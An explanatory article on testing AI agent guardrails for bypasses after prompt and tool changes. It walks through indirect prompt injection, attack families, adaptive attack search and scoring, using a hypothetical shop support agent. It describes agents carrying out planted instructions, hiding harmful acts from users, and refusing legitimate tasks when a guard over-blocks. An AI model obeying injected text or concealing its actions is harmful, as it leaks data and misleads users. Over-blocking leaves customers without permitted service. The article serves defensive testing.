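# Testing agent guardrails for bypasses after tool and prompt changes

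## Agents, guardrails and what changes between releases

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on its instructions and what the tools return. It can answer a customer, change a file or place an order without a person carrying out the steps. Because its mistakes affect other systems, developers add guardrails. A guardrail is any control meant to stop an agent from breaking a stated policy. Examples include a sentence in the agent's instructions, a classifier that scans its replies, a permission check and a required human approval.

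Security teams test guardrails before release by trying to bypass them. A bypass occurs when the agent does something the policy forbids even though the guardrail is active. If someone later shortens the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before any user message) or connects another tool, the test results describe an agent that differs from the one in service. Whether those results still apply depends on what the guardrail uses to make its decision, which may be a short list of permissions or nearly everything in the agent.

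### The agent loop

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent on its support desk. Version 1 has two tools, one to read customers' tickets and one to look up orders. It also has two guardrails. The first is a rule in the system prompt that the model may share order details only with the customer who placed the order. The second is an output classifier, a separate, smaller model that scans each reply before it goes out and blocks any that appears to expose personal data. This set-up is ordinary. For example, a code sample from OpenAI has a support agent with an output guardrail that trips when the agent starts solving algebra for a user.

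When a ticket comes in, the application around the model combines the system prompt, the list of tools and the request into one text and sends it to the model. The model may respond by asking to use a tool, for instance to look up an order by its number. Ordinary code, not the model, runs the lookup, adds the tool call and its result to the text, and sends it all back to the model. InfoQ (2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the text also includes the model's reasoning steps and the cycle ends when the model writes a closing message to the user. If the user replies, the next prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls, according to OpenAI's own account of Codex. The text therefore keeps growing towards the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call, and in a long session the application may have to shorten it.

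The privacy rule, the tool list, the customer's complaint and the contents of the order database all reach the model as text in one sequence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regards this as the underlying cause of the security problem. According to its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, current agents generally have to combine trusted developer instructions with other task data in one input, and an attacker can exploit the lack of separation between them.

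This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent reads, such as an email or web page, to redirect what it does. Anyone can open a ticket at the shop, so someone who wants another customer's address can submit one that contains directions for the agent instead of a complaint. Once the ticket tool returns that text, it is in the same stream as the privacy rule, and the model may act on it. The attacker doesn't need access to the system prompt or the shop's servers. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the "EchoLeak" flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, now patched, through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

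Tools add to the stream through their definitions and the results they return. A tool definition is the tool's name, description and input format, which the model reads to decide when and how to call the tool. The tool implementation is the code that runs when the model calls the tool, and the model does not see this code.

Agents commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The protocol's *Architecture overview* describes programs called MCP servers that publish tool definitions, which the agent's application combines into one list for the model. When the model calls a tool, the application sends the call to the right server and returns the result to the model.

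### Where guardrails act, and what each depends on

OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* sorts controls by position. Input guardrails run before the main model, output guardrails check the final reply, tool guardrails check the arguments or results of a tool call, and human approval pauses the run before a side effect such as a cancellation or a shell command. This grouping is also useful for testing, because a guardrail's position determines which text or event reaches it. Two more kinds of control operate inside the model's own processing, and another operates outside the agent.

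The shop's privacy rule is an instruction in the system prompt. No separate mechanism enforces it, so it works only to the extent that the model, given the entire stream, follows it. Its effect depends on the rest of the system prompt, the tool definitions, the contents of tickets and orders, and the model version. It is the easiest guardrail to write and has the most dependencies.

Trained refusals come from the company that built the model. Through methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer training, the model acquires a tendency to decline certain requests. Editing the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still affect refusals, because they depend on both the model version and the text in the context window. Real Python's *guardrails* entry reserves the word for controls applied around a model, which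 excludes training. A wider sense that includes training is more practical for bypass testing, because a tester who watches the support agent decline to reveal an address often cannot tell whether the prompt rule or the training was responsible. A release that removes one of them may leave the agent relying on the other more heavily than anyone has tested.

Input and output classifiers are separate models with a narrower job. Llama Guard, Meta's widely used family of them, sorts text into fixed categories of harm. A classifier's verdict depends on its weights, its threshold and, less obviously, the text that the application passes to it. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a disk-wiping command, on which Llama Guard's verdict will vary with the surrounding text even though the deletion is always irreversible. *AgentGuardian* (2026) similarly criticizes prompt filters for checking the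 text going in and out but ignoring the sequence of steps an agent carries out. Such filters can miss a leak that results from several tool calls that each look harmless.

Some classifiers depend on the agent's purpose as well. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes an input guardrail that admits only requests within an agent's "functional boundary", the work it is supposed to do. Of the several designs compared, a classifier fine-tuned on examples did well on the agents in its training data. It did worse on other agents and when an existing agent's boundary moved, as it would if a support agent began issuing refunds, so it needed periodic retraining. The chosen design instead uses a general language model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) as the classifier.

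Checks on tool calls are closer to the harm because they examine an action just before it happens. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a component that intercepts user inputs, tool registrations, tool calls, tool results and the agent's responses, and runs different checkers on different events. One checker looks for planted instructions in tool results. Another assesses whether the user's intent and the context support any call that would change something. Such a check depends on the tool's name and arguments, the conversation so far, and whether someone has correctly marked which tools are read-only. When a language model does the checking, as it does here, the result also depends on that model and its prompt. Simpler checks apply written rules, and a rule that refers to a tool by name stops matching if a developer renames the tool.

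The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers attach standard annotations to a tool, declaring for example that it is read-only or that its effects are destructive. A tool without annotations counts as destructive by default. The protocol's post on tool annotations (2026) notes that many servers ship without them, that client applications differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults, and that a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes data as read-only. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

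Permissions and network limits are enforced outside the model. Examples are a credential that can read only the current customer's orders, a firewall that lets the agent reach only two addresses, and a container that confines its code to one folder. These controls act on the operation itself, so neither the system prompt nor the model's reasoning affects whether it is allowed, and no wording in a ticket can widen a database permission. The outcome depends on the permission list, the credentials, and the tool implementation that uses them. This makes enforcement outside the model the main case in which an old test result can remain valid after a prompt change. Adding a tool can still invalidate that result, because the tool may need new access. An email tool, for example, needs a route to a mail server, which somebody has to open.

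Human approval depends on two decisions. The software decides which actions to show a person, and the person decides whether to allow them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which deny rules first block some actions, allow rules then approve low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. Developers set these rules according to how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. People who get too many requests click "approve" by reflex, but too few requests let irreversible damage through. The person's judgement also depends on what the dialog displays. The Model Context Protocol's tool specification recommends showing users the inputs of a tool call before it goes to the server, but applications may skip this. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) identifies another weakness, which is that many automatic guards give only a binary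 verdict, so every case they cannot resolve goes to the user. Its own system separates "ask" from "refuse". The settings of the other guardrails therefore partly determine how often people have to decide, and about what.

### What a configuration includes

If guardrails depend on this many parts, a test result needs a label that lists the parts. Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, supplies most of one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on regression testing for agents, defines an agent as a tuple

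A = (π, T, μ, ω)

where π is the prompt, T the set of tools, μ the model with its version, temperature and sampling parameters, and ω the orchestration, meaning the code that governs tool selection and the order of steps. This serves his purpose, which is to find out whether an agent has become worse at its task. For guardrails the definition needs a fifth part, γ, for the guardrail settings: thresholds, the classifier's own version and prompt, allow and deny lists, credentials, approval rules. A configuration is then the exact combination (π, T, μ, ω, γ) that somebody tested. Two configurations are the same only if all five parts match.

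| Part | What a release may change | Guardrails whose decision it can alter directly |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Wording, order, length, examples | Prompt rules, trained refusals |
| Tool definitions | Tools added, removed or renamed; descriptions; input formats | Prompt rules, trained refusals, tool-call checks, approval rules |
| Tool implementations | Code, data returned, systems contacted | Permissions and network limits, checks on tool results |
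| Model | Version, temperature, sampling parameters | Prompt rules, trained refusals |
| Orchestration | What enters the stream, how the application shortens it, retries, where checks run | Any guardrail that relies on the application to pass it text or events |
| Guardrail settings | Thresholds, classifier version, lists, credentials | Classifiers, tool-call checks, permissions, approval |

The last column covers direct effects only. A new model version doesn't change an output classifier's weights or threshold, but the model may phrase its replies differently, so the classifier receives text unlike the text it was tested on. Settings can also become stricter or looser. A stricter filter may catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests, which is called over-blocking.

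An agent's configuration can change without a release. In Bhardwaj's opening illustration, a support agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday, the provider silently updates the model, and by Wednesday the agent routes only 71% correctly. The team learns of the drop from customers' complaints. The figures are hypothetical and concern accuracy rather than guardrail bypasses, but the mechanism is the same. Outside tools can also change between releases. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server's set of tools may change over time, and a server that has declared support for change notices should send them to applications that subscribe. The July 2026 version also lets applications cache the tool list for a stated period, according to the protocol's release post. The specification allows the list to vary with the caller's authorization, so a team that runs its bypass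 tests from an account with narrow rights may be testing fewer tools than its customers' agent has.

Some things that affect an agent fall outside the definition. Tickets and order records change by the minute, but those changes don't count as a new configuration. Long-term memory is harder to classify. The survey by Qi and colleagues includes a "learn" stage in which an agent updates its own memory and search indexes. Such an agent can behave differently in March than it did in January, even if all five parts are unchanged. The shop's agent has no such memory.

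Version 2 of the agent has a one-paragraph system prompt instead of a full page, and the privacy rule is now a single line. The agent also has two new tools, one to send email and one to issue refunds. OpenAI's practical guide to building agents distinguishes data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which change something. Version 1 had only data tools, and the two new ones are action tools. The model, orchestration and guardrail settings stay the same, so only π and T change in the tuple.

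The email tool is a small addition to the code, but it lets data leave without passing through the output classifier. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Version 1 fully met the first two conditions, but it could communicate externally only by replying to the customer whose ticket it had open, and the output classifier checked that reply. Version 2 can email any address, and it sends the body of the email as an argument of a tool call, which a classifier attached to the final reply never receives. Refunds fall outside both guardrails because the privacy rule does not cover them and a refund to the wrong person need not contain any personal data for the classifier to catch.

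## What counts as a bypass

A tester can record a bypass only after establishing that somebody tried to make the agent break the policy, that the forbidden act took place, and that the guardrail meant to prevent it was switched on. The act may be a tool call that moves money or a reply that gives a customer somebody else's address. If version 2 refunds an order to the wrong person, the shop has lost money, but the refund alone does not establish a bypass.

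### Near misses of the definition

A jailbreak is an attack on a model's trained refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as rewriting a harmful request, or changing the model's settings, to get the model to comply. Sometimes the model complies only in words. A customer who talks a shop's support agent into swearing has jailbroken it, but this is not a bypass if the shop's policy has no rule about language. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar distinction in the rules of its Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information are out of scope. Text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent is in scope if it leads to a harmful action or a leak and works at least 50% of the time. The 50% threshold may suit a bounty program, but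 it is too strict for a release test, because even one success in ten tries is a bypass.

Injected instructions often have no effect. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection in agents that ask clarifying questions, labels whether the agent followed, rejected or ignored the injected instruction. Only a followed instruction can produce a bypass, but rejected and ignored instructions still count as attempts in the denominator of the bypass rate.

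A policy gap is a separate case, in which someone gets the agent to do something harmful that no rule forbids. The wrong refund in version 2 is a policy gap as long as the shop has no written rule on refunds. Some published test prompts are also labeled as violations when no rule forbids answering them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written as violations of AI providers' usage policies, and found that answering many of them would break no reasonable reading of those policies. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A high "success rate" on such prompts reflects the choice of prompts more than any weakness in the model.

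### Four cases from the support agent

In the harder cases, the shop allows refunds only on a customer's own order and only within thirty days of delivery, unless a manager approves an exception. A permission check outside the model enforces ownership, but the thirty-day limit appears only in the system prompt. The shop has also added an input classifier that screens tickets for planted instructions.

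In the first case, a malicious ticket gets past the input classifier and the agent calls the refund tool on a stranger's order, but the permission check rejects the call. This counts as a miss by the classifier but not a bypass of the guardrails as a whole, because no refund goes through. The miss still deserves its own record, because only the permission check prevented the loss.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a benchmark that compares what agents say with what they do, counts forbidden tool calls before the enforcement layer acts on them and separately checks whether personal data reached the reply. Under a neutral system prompt, enforcement cut leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the samples were too small to reveal a drop of less than about 10 points. A team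 that records only completed harm could easily credit the model with the improvement. If a later release gives the refund tool wider credentials, the same attempts will start to succeed.

In the second case, a customer persuades the agent to refund an order delivered three months ago. After issuing the refund, the agent writes a reply containing what looks like personal data, and the output classifier blocks it. The run is a bypass of the thirty-day rule because the refund had already gone out, although the block may have prevented a separate privacy breach. A dashboard that counts blocked replies would still list the run as a success for the guardrails.

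A violation counts as a bypass only if someone was attempting one. If a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent, on its own initiative, refunds an order that is past the limit, that is an ordinary agent error, though the shop loses just as much money. Such errors are common enough to distort a test. When Cartagena and Teixeira gave their models legitimate requests for permitted data, 147 of 3,887 runs (3.8%) still triggered the check for forbidden actions. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 was asked to verify a single logging setting, but after retrieving it, the model requested the entire configuration. The benchmark treats these runs as false positives of the scoring rule, but requesting a whole configuration that the task didn't call for is arguably a real violation. Either way, some violations flagged in an attack test would have been flagged without the attack, and the tester needs to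 run the same tasks with no attacker to estimate how many.

In the last case, a customer falsely claims that a manager has approved a late refund, and the agent pays it. If the policy requires an approval recorded in the order system, this is a bypass, even though the customer did nothing but lie. If the policy says only "with a manager's approval" and the agent has no way to check for one, the agent arguably did as instructed. The fault is then in the policy, and the shop should add a way to verify approvals before it works on a stronger guardrail.

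A tester can check whether the agent responds to the claim or to the record by sending the same ticket twice, once with an approval on file and once without. *AgentBoundary* (2026) bases its benchmark on this kind of contrast, keeping the tools, state and available actions fixed while varying the facts that decide permission.

### Scoring what the agent did and what it said

A release test may involve thousands of runs, so software usually has to decide which were bypasses. Ordinary code can do this when the evidence is in the agent's actions. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), an injection benchmark, each check is a true-or-false function of the tool calls, their arguments and the emails the agent sent. Each case combines its checks into two formulas, one for whether the agent finished the user's task and one for whether the attack succeeded. The formulas are independent because an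 agent can finish the task and carry out the attack in the same run.

An action check always gives the same verdict on the same record, but that verdict can be wrong. A check that looks for an email to one address misses the same data sent to another. *Beyond Instruction Override* counts a check that raises an error as false, so a bug in an attack check can make an agent look safer than it is. A check can also be too broad, which is one possible explanation for the 3.8% above. A call in the log shows only what the agent asked for, and the tool may have rejected it.

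Scoring by words means reading the agent's reply, either by searching for refusal phrases or by having a language model judge it. Some outcomes need this, such as whether a free-form email reveals a customer's medical condition. But the reply is poor evidence of what the agent did. An attack can succeed without the final answer mentioning it, as *Spider-Sense* (2026) points out, and simple text matching cannot reliably tell a security refusal from a technical failure such as an invalid tool parameter. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, then departed from its refusal on 52% of those requests once it had tools. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, when the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave 266 replies that refused and leaked no data. A scorer reading only the replies would have passed all 266 runs, although the model had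 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them.

Judge models make errors of their own, and the errors vary with the text they receive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges of harmful text on outputs produced under attack and found many of them close to random guessing, with accuracy depending heavily on which model had written the text. Chouldechova and colleagues show what this does to a measured rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

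TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply that on the first system the judge flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, and on the second 76% and 16%. If a prompt edit changes how the support agent phrases its replies, a judge could in the same way report a difference between two versions that are equally safe. Checking its overall accuracy would not be enough to rule this out. The team needs human labels on a sample from each version.

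Several benchmarks therefore use code wherever it can settle the question and a judge for the rest. *COPEX* (2026), which tests attacks on agents connected through the Model Context Protocol, scores 10 of its attack types mainly by deterministic checks and 15 by a judge that reads the full record of the run. *Beyond Instruction Override* shows its judge only the relevant field, such as the body of an email, which code extracts first. The judge answers one yes-or-no question about it three times, and the majority answer decides. This hides from the judge which model wrote the text, but it also removes context that might matter. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) lets its judge of unsafe actions answer "ambiguous" when the evidence is insufficient. This is a sensible option for a release test, provided that a person then reads the ambiguous runs and they are not counted as safe by default.

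### Two schemes in practice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, that combines both kinds of scoring. Its "tool judge" is ordinary code that compares the agent's behavior with a target action. It checks the function name and arguments for agents that call tools, the command run or files modified for coding agents, and the click or page visit for agents that operate a screen. Its "prompt judge" is a language model that scores the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion is always concealment, meaning that the visible response gives the user no sign of the planted instruction or the harmful act. The prompt judge receives the transcript without the attacker's text, so that text can't influence its verdict.

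An attack passes the prompt judge if every score exceeds 7. The organizers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. The sample rubrics label scores of 7 to 8 as success, so it is unclear whether a score of exactly 7 should count. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both judges, 7 use only the tool judge and 2 use only the prompt judge. A "success" in the overall total can therefore mean that the agent acted and hid it, only that it acted, or only that a language model gave its response high enough scores.

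A team counting bypasses should not require the agent to conceal what it did, because an agent that forwards confidential files and then admits it has still broken the policy. Concealment is reasonable to study separately, since users rarely read tool logs. Requiring it can lower the rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, but apparently only about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off any classifiers and filters they normally run, so the rates cannot count as bypasses of those filters.

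*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) describes VERA, a testing framework that bases its verdicts on evidence from execution. Each test case consists of a target violation, a starting state for the environment, and a verifier, a short program that decides whether the violation occurred. The agent runs in a sandbox with working email, code-hosting, payment and messaging services. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs every call, the true result, and the result the agent received, which may have been altered. A second agent plays the attacker and adjusts its approach over up to ten turns.

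The verifier first checks the final state of the environment, for example whether a transfer exists in the payment service. If that state cannot show whether a bypass occurred, the verifier checks the tool calls. It relies on the reply only when the text itself is the violation, as when an agent discloses a password. This order gives the right answer in the shop's second case because the refund is in the payment records regardless of what happened to the reply. Planting an attack in a tool result never counts as success by itself.

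VERA guards mainly against overcounting violations. When the attacking agent reports success, the verifier has to confirm it, which removes exaggerated claims. When the agent reports failure, the framework records a failure without running the verifier, so any violation the agent overlooked goes uncounted. The verifiers can also be wrong, because a language model writes them. Once written, a verifier gives consistent verdicts, but it may be testing for the wrong thing.

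Across four agent products, including Codex and Claude Code, Feng and colleagues report attack success rates of 90.6% when the attacker controlled only the user's messages and 93.9% when it could also alter tool results. Agents completed 70.5% of the benign tasks. A benign task passes only if the whole job is done correctly, while a single harmful change is enough for an attack to succeed. This difference in scoring may account for some of the 20-point gap between benign tasks and user-message attacks, which Feng and colleagues attribute to their adaptive attacker.

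### What a rate has to state

The attack success rate is the number of successful bypasses divided by the number of attempts, but "attempt" can be defined in different ways. The Arena let participants try an attack, read the response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Its 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The organizers divide by chats, which counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure although no judge examined it. The rate also depends on the number of tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of 89% against 31% in which the first method could succeed with any of 392 responses and the second had only one. To be usable, a rate should be reported with its denominator, the attacker's means, the number of tries and the scoring rule.

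Even a well-specified attack success rate can be low for the wrong reason. An agent that refuses everything has a rate of zero, and so does one that never uses its tools. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's attack runs, but it made no tool call at all in 74% of the attack runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models they tested stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. *AgentBoundary* therefore measures safety on harmful requests, completion of legitimate tasks and over-refusal separately. A report on a guardrail must give its over-blocking rate alongside the attack success rate.

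Counting every block on a harmless task as over-blocking would overstate the problem. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests conversational attacks on tool-using agents, ran two defenses on 1,242 benign episodes each. Tool-Guard blocked something in 2.6% of them, and every block stopped a call that the task did not authorize, even though no attacker was present. Policy-Guard intervened in 24.7%. Some of its blocks were also correct, and it delayed 175 authorized calls only until the agent had completed a step such as asking for confirmation. The serious problem was the 147 authorized calls that it never let through, which occurred in 101 episodes (8.1%), 100 of which failed. A shop choosing between these guards needs to know how often each one permanently blocks authorized calls as well as how often it intervenes, because a customer may accept an extra confirmation but not a missing refund.

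Guards tend to raise false alarms on the most sensitive tools. *StepGuard* (2026) analyzed 307 false alarms by its own guard model and found that 43.6% were benign uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7%, the agent had safely handled suspicious content. A test of the shop's over-blocking should therefore include many ordinary refunds and some tickets containing an attack that the agent correctly ignores.

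Rates also need a breakdown by type of harm, because an average gives every attack the same weight. CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and reported an average attack success rate of 57% across five injected tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. The others were running a malicious script, giving away a two-factor authentication code, sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet that day, and stealing and deleting the user's largest files before demanding a ransom. The script task often succeeded, and CAISI singled it out as a disproportionate risk because a script can open the way to many further attacks. The file theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email. If a new version made the harmless email attack 30 percentage points less successful and the script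 attack 30 points more successful, with the other three unchanged, the average would still be 57%.

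## How testers search for a bypass

To look for a bypass in version 2 of the support agent, a security team first writes down the policy and the harms it wants to prevent, maps what an attacker can reach, and decides what knowledge and resources to assume the attacker has. Then it attempts the attacks, scores them, and reports its findings. The planning has a large effect on the result. In 2026, two research groups attacked agents that ran on the same model and were protected by the same injection classifier. One group reported a success rate of 4.6% and the other 52.46%. Most of that difference probably comes from the kind of attacker each group chose to simulate.

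### The steps of an engagement

The team turns each policy rule into one or more forbidden acts that a tester can try to cause and a script can check for. Under the shop's refund rules, the forbidden acts are refunding a stranger's order and refunding an order after the thirty-day limit. Under the privacy rule, the forbidden act is emailing one customer's details to someone else. The team ranks these acts by damage and aims most of its attempts at the most damaging ones.

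A ready-made test set may not cover the harms that worry a particular business. For example, AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich, puts an agent in simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments and pairs legitimate user tasks with malicious "injection tasks". It had no tasks for malicious scripts, bulk file theft or automated phishing, so CAISI added them. CAISI also fixed bugs in the existing scenarios.

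The next step is to list every place where an outsider's text enters the agent's context and every tool the agent could then misuse. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates attacks on agents, treats the user, the software that runs the agent and any defense the operator installed as trusted, and whatever a tool returns as untrusted. This suits a personal assistant, but the shop's agent takes requests from customers, any of whom may be dishonest, so its list needs to include the chat itself as well as tickets and, say, the delivery notes that customers type at checkout. With these three entry points and two tools, version 1 had six combinations to test. Version 2 adds two tools, which raises the total to twelve.

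The team also has to decide how much the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input shifts the output. An attacker with black-box access to scores can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. An attacker with generation-only access sees only the final text. A customer of the shop has generation-only access, and somebody who plants text in a ticket may learn only whether the refund arrived.

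Budgets vary just as widely. GCG, a well-known gradient attack, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, and they don't think it does if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. A shop can reasonably choose a smaller budget for a routine release as long as it reports the figure. A day of GPU time may not be worthwhile for a single refund, but it might be for an attack text that works on every order.

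Testers draw on families of attacks to attempt a bypass. The families in this table overlap, but each tests a different assumption behind a guardrail.

| Attack family | What it tests | Where it applies in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | Whether the agent accepts a claim of permission in place of a record | Late refunds that need a manager's approval |
| Planted task | Whether the agent separates the user's request from instructions in a tool result | Tickets that lead to an unrequested email |
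| Changed argument | Whether anything checks where a value came from | A legitimate refund with the wrong amount |
| Imitated format | Whether the agent can tell the application's own markers from copies in the data | Tickets that resemble internal notices |
| Splitting | Whether a guardrail assesses a sequence of steps or each step alone | Order details that leave in several small emails |
| Escalation | Whether a refusal lasts through a long conversation | Repeated requests in the support chat |

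The planted task and the changed argument need separate tests because they defeat different controls. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack "control flow-based" if it needs a tool that the user's task doesn't require, and "data flow-based" if it only manipulates the arguments of a tool the task already uses. Limiting the agent to the tools a task requires can stop a planted instruction to send an email, but it won't prevent a wrong amount in a refund the customer requested.

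A list of effective attacks for one kind of agent may be of little use for another. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies and ranked them separately for three kinds of agent: those that call tools, those that write code and those that operate a screen. Only one strategy appeared in the top three for more than one kind of agent.

Scoring follows the rules for bypasses, but an automated attacker optimizes for a high score, which it can get by exploiting a fault in the scorer without bypassing the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

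The report should include results from the same attacks on the agent with the guardrail switched off. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any guardrail on that agent would have appeared to work.

### Replaying a fixed suite

The easiest way to make the attempts is to replay a fixed suite, a stored set of attacks that stays the same for every version. A fixed suite is well suited to comparing releases because any change in how often the attacks succeed has to come from the new configuration or from chance. If an attack that version 1 blocked repeatedly now succeeds on most tries against version 2, the team has found a weakness and already has a case that reproduces it.

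A low attack success rate on a fixed suite is harder to interpret, because it depends on how familiar the attacks are to the model. He and colleagues ran several stock attack templates from AgentDojo against an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One widely known template succeeded in 1.47% of cases, and another, which impersonates the user, in 32.99%. They suspect that developers have trained recent models on the best-known templates. If so, a suite of old attacks would partly measure what was in the training data.

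Two studies can also measure very different attack success rates against the same defense, even when both use fixed attacks. Spotlighting marks untrusted text with delimiters so that the model can tell data from instructions. With AgentDojo's stock attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against this kind of defense. Ma and colleagues measured 51.7% against spotlighting on GPT-4o-mini. One likely reason is the model behind the agent, and another may be how each group implemented the defense. A published rate for spotlighting is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in the shop's configuration.

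A guardrail can also reduce successful attacks to zero by removing too much text. PIGuard, the classifier that both 2026 studies attacked, looks for planted instructions. In Ma and colleagues' setup, it scored each sentence of a tool result and deleted any it flagged before the agent read the result. It stopped every fixed attack in their main experiments, on all five models. On GPT-4o-mini, it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 66.7% to 43.9%, because it deleted some information the agent needed.

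Older attacks are still useful alongside newer ones. Against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the standard attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases and the attacks that AutoDojo generated succeeded in 52.4%. Ma and colleagues did not let their search return an existing attack unchanged, because they wanted to measure what generation adds. Real attackers can use whichever text works better, so a team that runs both kinds of test should use the more successful attack for each target.

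### Automated adaptive search

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the particular target behaves. CAISI reported an early measurement of how much this matters for agents in January 2025. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded against it 11% of the time.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organized a red-teaming exercise to develop attacks specifically for that model. The red teamers worked with a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. On held-out tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so it didn't work only on the tasks it was written for. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the deployment.

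A program can also do the revising. It proposes a text, observes what the target does, revises the text and repeats until the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues built three versions of this loop. The first uses gradients to guide the revisions, which they found unreliable for language models because a small change in wording can shift the output unpredictably. The second trains a language model to write attacks by reinforcement learning, using scores from the target as the reward. The third keeps a population of candidate texts and has a language model mutate the better ones.

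They tested 12 published defenses with these attacks and with human testers, choosing for each defense the method they expected to work best. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and against "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The defenses that consist of added prompt text did not change which types of attack worked.

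These rates cannot be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure and varied the attack. Ma and colleagues also object that some of the results relied on feedback from human experts, the defenses' internal scores, and a view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They argue that such results show that a defense can be broken in principle, but that other teams cannot easily reproduce the results or run the attacks at scale. They add that Nasr and colleagues did not test any defenses that constrain the agent's actions from outside the model, the type that held up best in Ma and colleagues' own tests.

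The two papers address different questions. Anyone who claims a guardrail is secure has to defend that claim against the strongest attacker available, while a team comparing two releases needs a bypass rate it can measure again next month, using an attacker it can afford to run.

AutoDojo is an attempt at such a measurement. Its simulated attacker controls one piece of text that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and doesn't know which defense is installed or what the user will ask. It has to write a single text that works across many requests. For a candidate text x and a set C of user requests, its score is

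S(x) = the sum over c in C of 1[the agent carries out the attacker's task in case c]

where the bracket equals 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it does not. The attacker sees only this total. A thief who redirects payments, for instance, can count the payments that arrive but not the ones that never came.

AutoDojo gives a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments, a ranking of the best texts so far and prompts it to suggest why some worked and others failed. The model then writes one new text, which AutoDojo tests on the defended agent and adds to the ranking. After six rounds, the search returns the best text generated.

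Six rounds raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 0.0% to 28.0%. Against DataFilter, a language model that removes injected instructions from tool results, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard looks for text that resembles an instruction, so it passed attacks written to look like ordinary business data. The adaptive rate against PIGuard was lower on the other models tested, at 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and caution against reading anything into small differences.

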